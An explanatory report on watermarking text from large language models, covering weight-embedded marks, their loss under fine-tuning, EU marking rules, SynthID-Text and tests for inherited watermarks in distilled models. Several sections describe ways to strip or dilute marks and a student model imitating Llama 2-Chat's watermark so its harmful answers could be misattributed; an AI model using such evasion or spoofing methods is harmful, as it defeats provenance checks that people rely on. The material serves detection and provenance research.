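The matrix P converts h into a form in which passages with similar meanings lie close together. S assigns the result to one or more of 254 groups of passages. G contains a green list for each group and raises the scores of the tokens on that list. The developer has to fit P and S to sample texts but doesn't have to retrain the language model.

A paraphrase usually falls into the same group as the original, so it tends to get the same green list. With Llama 2 7B and a 1% false alarm rate, OpenStamp's detector detected 90.7% of paraphrased texts, compared with 60.2% for the distilled green-list watermark. On unaltered texts, OpenStamp detected at least 99.9% at a perplexity of about 13.3, while the distilled watermark and GaussMark detected 45–55% at similar perplexity.

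For each token in a text, the detector divides the probability under the marked model by the probability under the original model, then averages the logarithms of these ratios. This uses more information than counting green tokens, but the developer must keep the original parameters secret, since anyone with both versions could subtract one from the other and recover ΔW. The method therefore can't protect a model whose unmarked version is already public. The score also has no universally valid p-value, because its usual value on unmarked text depends on who or what wrote the text.

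A user might try to discard the marked layer and train a new one. When Bakshi and colleagues did this, the model's perplexity was still about 350 after 800 million tokens of training, compared with 15.1 with the original layer. Ordinary fine-tuning is a greater threat. After fine-tuning on instructions and answers, OpenStamp still detected essentially all news-style texts but only 69.9% of answers to instructions. Detection of the distilled watermark fell to 95.2% for news-style texts and 9.0% for answers. During fine-tuning on web text, OpenStamp stayed ahead of the three rival methods over 2,500 steps, but detection declined for every method.

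In *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification*, Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard (2026) fine-tuned OpenStamp models on web text with low-rank adapters for 500 steps. The detection rate fell to 28.8% for Llama 2 7B and 11.6% for Mistral 7B. Their texts had only 64 tokens, about a third of the length in the original tests, which makes detection harder. But at the same length, models quantized to 8 bits or pruned by 30% still had detection rates of 85.6–94.8%, so fine-tuning must account for most of the drop.

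They also worked out what determines the loss. Let d(v) be the amount that the watermark adds to the score of token v, and r(v) the amount by which a later modification changes that score. The average evidence per token then changes by approximately

Cov(d, r)

with the covariance weighted by the marked model's probabilities. It is negative when the modification tends to lower the tokens that the watermark raised. In the experiments, this formula predicted the direction and approximate size of the loss from fine-tuning. The team also derived an upper limit on the share of watermarked texts that the detector would miss, but in all eight tests the limit was 100%, so it offered no guarantee.

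### What the EU Code asks of open-weight models

European rules have made watermark durability a practical question for developers. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable way, and a Code of Practice describes how they can comply. Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025), a law firm's summary of the code's first draft, reports that the draft suggested marks "encoded in the weights during training" for open-weight models, to make compliance easier for companies that build products on those models.

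The European Commission (2026) published the final Code in June. The Code's first commitment covers machine-readable marking and the non-removal of marks. Where necessary, signatories must combine at least two layers of marking, such as metadata and a watermark, according to Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026). The Commission's official explanation of the final Code, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, does not mention open-weight models. It says the Code is voluntary and adds no obligations to those in the AI Act, so the Code can't by itself oblige a developer to put a watermark into a model's parameters.

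The AI Act's marking duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to older ones since 2 December. A company that offers a chatbot built on someone else's open-weight model can use a decoding-based watermark. A weights-based watermark would matter more for people who run the model themselves. In its explanation, the Commission asks for marking that is "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible". The feasibility condition is important for text from open-weight models because none of the methods tested so far reliably withstands prolonged fine-tuning on general text.

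## Using an inherited watermark as evidence of where training data came from

A company that accuses a competitor of training on its chatbot's answers may offer a trace of its watermark in the competitor's model as evidence. The green-list experiments show that such traces exist, but several large providers use other methods to mark their text.

### The watermarks in use

Google's Gemini chatbots use a watermark called SynthID-Text. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how SynthID-Text picks each token. The software draws 2^m candidates from the model's probabilities and enters them in a knockout tournament with m rounds. A hash of the preceding tokens gives every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1 for each round. The candidates compete in pairs, and the higher number wins, until one is left. To detect the watermark,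 a program averages these numbers over the tokens of a text and checks whether there are more 1s than chance would give.

The tournament leaves each token's probability unchanged when averaged over all possible keys, so researchers call the watermark distortion-free. But with any single key, the tournament favors the same tokens whenever a window recurs. A student can learn this regularity just as it learns a green list, and a longer window should likewise make it harder to learn.

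Claude's version of SynthID-Text uses the key and "a few words that come before" to make each choice, according to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), which does not give the exact number. Anthropic announced the watermark for future models in August and has since extended it to many older ones (*How Claude marks AI-generated content*). OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* set out a phased approach to text watermarking in October. Mistral followed in December with a variant of Aaronson's watermark that uses many keys.

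### Why the tests of SynthID-Text disagree

Pan and colleagues used a watermarked teacher, GLM-4-9b-chat, to generate 200,000 question-answer pairs, and fine-tuned Llama-7B on them for three epochs. They then prompted the student with unrelated web text and scored its output in batches of a million tokens. They count the token being chosen as part of the window, so their n equals k + 1, and the table lists their results by k.

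| Window length k | Median p-value, green list | Median p-value, SynthID-Text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 × 10⁻²⁵⁹⁷⁹ | 6 × 10⁻⁴⁰²⁸ |
| 1 | 5 × 10⁻²⁵³⁷ | 6 × 10⁻⁸⁸⁷ |
| 2 | 2 × 10⁻²³ | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.64 |

The green-list trace was no longer detectable at k = 3, nor the SynthID-Text trace at k = 2. The SynthID-Text result may understate what the student learned. In the same experiment, the unwatermarked comparison gave a median p-value of 0.99 at k = 2, where a well-calibrated test would give about 0.5. The watermarked student's 0.58 was therefore a clear shift towards the watermark, but the baseline was too high for that shift to produce a significant p-value.

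*TextSeal* reports the opposite result. Its team, which includes Sander and Fernandez from the original radioactivity study, had a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solve 5,000 mathematics problems and write out its reasoning with each of three watermarks at k = 3: Aaronson's, SynthID-Text and TextSeal, a two-key version of Aaronson's. None of them uses a green list. After discarding wrong or repetitive solutions, the team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on the remaining 2,000 to 2,400 for each watermark. All three watermarks were detectable after fine-tuning, with p-values far below the usual thresholds. For TextSeal, the p-value was about 10⁻⁸⁴, or 10⁻¹¹⁰ when the test gave more weight to positions where the next token was hard to predict.

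The two teams used very different tests. Pan and colleagues let the student write freely, so at k = 2 or 3 many windows in its text were rare or absent in the training data. They found almost no trace of the watermark after windows that made up less than about 0.005% of the training data. The TextSeal team used the supervised, open-access test, which is the easiest version, and fed the student the same solutions it had trained on, so every window they scored came from the training data.

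The experiments also differed in their models, subject and training data, but Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) provide a closer comparison in *Watermark Basins*, where they used the same DeepSeek teacher, student model and collection of mathematics problems as the TextSeal team. Sander and colleagues' closed-access test detected only 8% of the 50 students they trained on SynthID-Text output at k = 3, at a 1% false alarm rate. The choice of test therefore probably explains most of the disagreement. The SynthID-Text watermark does pass into a student at k = 3, but counting tokens in the student's own writing rarely detects it.

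### A closed-access test that compares keys

Chang and colleagues developed another test, WM-Basin, for suspect models that the tester can only query. It is based on how the suspect's text would change another model's parameters if that model were trained on it. The test has five steps.

1. The tester sends the suspect 1,900 prompts on one subject and keeps the first 512 tokens of each answer, about a million tokens in total.
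2. The teacher answers 512 other prompts on the same subject, first under its real key and then under each of 999 decoy keys that it has never used in service.
3. A small unmarked model, the probe, reads each set of answers. The tester computes the average gradient for the set, which is the direction in which the probe's parameters would have to move to make those answers more probable.
4. The tester removes from every gradient the 100 directions in which the gradients from ordinary models' answers vary most. These mainly reflect the subject and format of the answers.
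5. The tester measures how closely the suspect's remaining gradient points in the same direction as each key's, using the cosine of the angle between them, and ranks the real key among the decoys.

If S(k) is the similarity for key k, k* is the real key and M is the number of decoys, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of decoys with S(k) ≥ S(k*)) / (M + 1)

With 999 decoys, the lowest possible p-value is 0.001, reached when the real key ranks above every decoy. If the suspect model was never exposed to the watermark, the real key is equally likely to take any rank among the thousand keys. A gradient also combines many slight preferences, so the test doesn't depend on finding the same windows again.

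In the main experiment, the team trained 1,200 students from 24 starting models for each window length k. At a 0.1% false alarm rate, WM-Basin detected 79% of the students at k = 1, 66% at k = 2 and 45% at k = 3. The older closed-access test detected 29%, 12% and 1%. The next table compares the two tests on other watermarks at k = 3 and a 1% false alarm rate, with 50 students per watermark.

| Watermark | WM-Basin | Older closed-access test |
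|---|---|---|
| Aaronson's | 100% | 10% |
| SynthID-Text | 96% | 8% |
| Green list (γ = 0.5) | 68% | 2% |

These students had learned almost entirely from one teacher, which favours detection. When the team replaced some of the marked solutions with unmarked ones from the same teacher, the test did no better than chance at k = 3 when 10% or less of the text was marked. It detected more than 90% of students once the marked share reached 75%. Sander and colleagues' older test detected a trace with closed access at a 10% marked share, but with a strong green-list bias, a shorter window and far more training text.

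The tester also has to guess which subject the student was trained on. At k = 3 and a 1% false alarm rate, WM-Basin detected 83% of students when the prompts came from the mathematics collection they had trained on. Detection fell to 10% with simpler school problems, 4% with programming tasks and 1% with general conversation.

Later training can also make the trace hard to detect with a closed-access test. After the k = 1 students were fine-tuned further on unmarked reasoning text, WM-Basin detected only 1% of them, while the open-access test on the original training text still detected 82%. The trace remained in the students' parameters but barely showed in their output.

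Chang and colleagues argue that WM-Basin mostly misses students that failed to learn the task, so a developer can avoid detection only by giving up the ability they wanted. Qwen3-8B-Base, one of their starting models, is an exception. After training at k = 3, it solved 87% of a set of school mathematics problems, but WM-Basin detected only 48% of its 50 versions at a 1% false alarm rate.

### Marking documents and benchmarks

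Authors, publishers and other owners of text can mark it by having a watermarked model reword it before release. Fernandez and colleagues studied this as a way to protect copyrighted documents or detect their use in training. The owner can use more computing power on each passage than a chatbot provider could, for instance by rewording it with a larger model. In the study's comparison, Aaronson's watermark offered the best balance between detectability and text quality.

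A data owner can more easily prove that a model was trained on its text than a chatbot provider can. The owner has the exact text, so it can run the supervised test, and it can watermark each document with a separate key. A trace of that key then points to one document and its copies, while a provider's key covers everything its model writes. However, the owner has to watermark the text before publishing it, because if the original wording is also online, a developer may train on that version, leaving no trace of the key in the model.

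This method is useful for benchmarks, because a model that has already seen the questions gets a misleadingly high score. In *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025), Sander and four co-authors reworded benchmark questions with a watermarked model, then trained one-billion-parameter models from scratch on data that included the reworded questions. When training on the questions raised a model's score on the science benchmark ARC-Easy by five percentage points, the watermark test gave a p-value of about 10⁻³. A benchmark's publisher can therefore detect contamination large enough to distort the results.

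*Radioactive Feedback* (October 2026) extends the idea to students that see only a teacher's scores and none of its text.

### What a positive result proves

A valid positive result is strong evidence that the suspect model trained on text marked with a particular key, but it doesn't show how the developer got the text. People publish chatbot answers on websites, in code repositories and in shared datasets, and a developer who collects web pages will pick some of them up. Anthropic marks Claude's output worldwide, including text that customers generate through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Its watermark contains nothing that identifies a user, an organisation or a conversation. A trace of Claude's key therefore can't show that a competitor queried Claude, let alone that the competitor deliberately broke the terms of service.

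Anthropic points out that when people use Claude to proofread, translate or summarise, the result can carry the watermark even if the ideas or original text came from elsewhere.

The type of test affects how plausible it is that a developer collected watermarked text by accident. Sander and colleagues' supervised, open-access test detected a watermark when only 1% of the fine-tuning data carried it, an amount that could be accidental. An accident is a less likely explanation for a positive result from WM-Basin, at least for a model like those in the experiments, because that test needed much more than 10% watermarked text to work.

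A provider may have stronger evidence if it kept the answers it gave to a suspicious account. A positive result on those answers does not by itself show that the model was trained on them, because other text marked with the same key could have taught it the same preferences. The provider can also run the test on new marked answers to similar questions. If the trace is much stronger on the recorded answers than on the new ones, the developer probably trained the model on the recorded answers or copies of them.

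The strength of such a claim also depends on when the provider chose the key and how many models it tested. Someone who tries a thousand keys on one innocent model will probably find at least one with a p-value near 0.001, and testing a thousand innocent models with one key produces about one such result on average. A provider could guard against choosing a key after seeing the results by depositing a cryptographic fingerprint of the key with a third party before it starts marking text. Independent checking is still difficult because only someone with the key can repeat the test, and WM-Basin also requires the teacher to generate text under the decoy keys.

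### Imitated watermarks

A student model that learns a watermark can write text that appears to come from the watermarked model. Gu and colleagues showed this with a student that imitated the green-list watermark of Llama 2-Chat, a model trained to refuse harmful requests. On a set of harmful questions, Llama 2-Chat answered none and the student answered 71%. A test for Llama 2-Chat's watermark gave the student's harmful answers a median p-value of 0.002, so a detector could wrongly attribute them to that model.

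The model the student started from already answered 80% of the questions, so the imitation did not make the student harmful. The watermark was also fairly weak. The answers had a median length of 593 tokens, and 200-token pieces gave a median p-value of only 0.04. At the common threshold of z = 4, a detector would not flag a typical answer. A lenient threshold would still flag many answers, and a better imitation might be flagged even at a strict one.

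Gu and colleagues conclude that a watermark should not be used to attribute text to a specific model or assign blame for it. They consider it suitable for detecting machine-written text, for example when a school or website restricts such work. Anthropic makes a stronger claim for its own watermark, that a detector can estimate the likelihood that Claude was involved in writing a text.

The objection is weaker for claims about training data. The imitating student carried Llama 2-Chat's watermark because it had trained on Llama 2-Chat's output, so testing the student would have led to the right conclusion. But if someone published a large amount of the student's text and another developer trained a model on it, that model might inherit the watermark, and testing it could lead to the wrong conclusion that it had trained on Llama 2-Chat's output.

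This seems unlikely to happen by accident, since the imitated text would have to make up a noticeable part of the training data. The imitated text would also carry a weaker watermark than the original, particularly with a long window. Still, an inherited watermark shows only that the training data contained its key's pattern. The provider needs other evidence, such as account records, to show that its own model wrote the text.

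### What a negative result proves

Failing to detect the watermark proves little, because a model can train on a provider's text without showing a detectable trace. The text may have been too small a share of the training data, or the tester may have asked about the wrong subject. Researchers have also shown that a developer can remove an inherited watermark while keeping most of what the model learned.

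Some of the provider's text may never have carried a watermark. Answers Claude gave before Anthropic introduced marking have none, and some older Claude models do not mark text reliably when a customer changes the sampling settings. Mistral turns marking on by default in its Vibe assistant but makes it optional for API customers, according to Mistral's *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency*. A developer collecting large amounts of training text would probably use the API.

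Training on text from several sources can also weaken each watermark. When Pan and colleagues trained a student on equal amounts of text from a green-list teacher and a SynthID-Text teacher, the green-list p-value rose from 4 × 10⁻²⁸ to 6 × 10⁻⁹, and the SynthID-Text p-value rose from 7 × 10⁻¹¹ to 0.003. Detection became even harder with more teachers, each using its own green-list key, although the student's performance hardly changed.

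Mistral's new watermark could cause a similar dilution within a single provider's text. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* explains that the software holds several sets of keys, called keyrings, and secretly picks one for each request so that repeated prompts get varied answers. Mistral tried up to 64 keyrings. Its main result is that the detector recognises 91–95% of 256-token responses at a 0.1% false alarm rate, but this applies to the marked text itself, not to models trained on it.

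In Gu and colleagues' study, the student model learned the watermark much less well with two green-list keys than with one. Both of TextSeal's keys passed to a student, but one of them marked about 90% of the tokens. If Mistral used 16 keyrings equally often, each would mark about 6% of the text, less than the share at which WM-Basin performed no better than chance. Mistral knows all its keys, so it could combine the evidence from them and might recover part of the lost signal.
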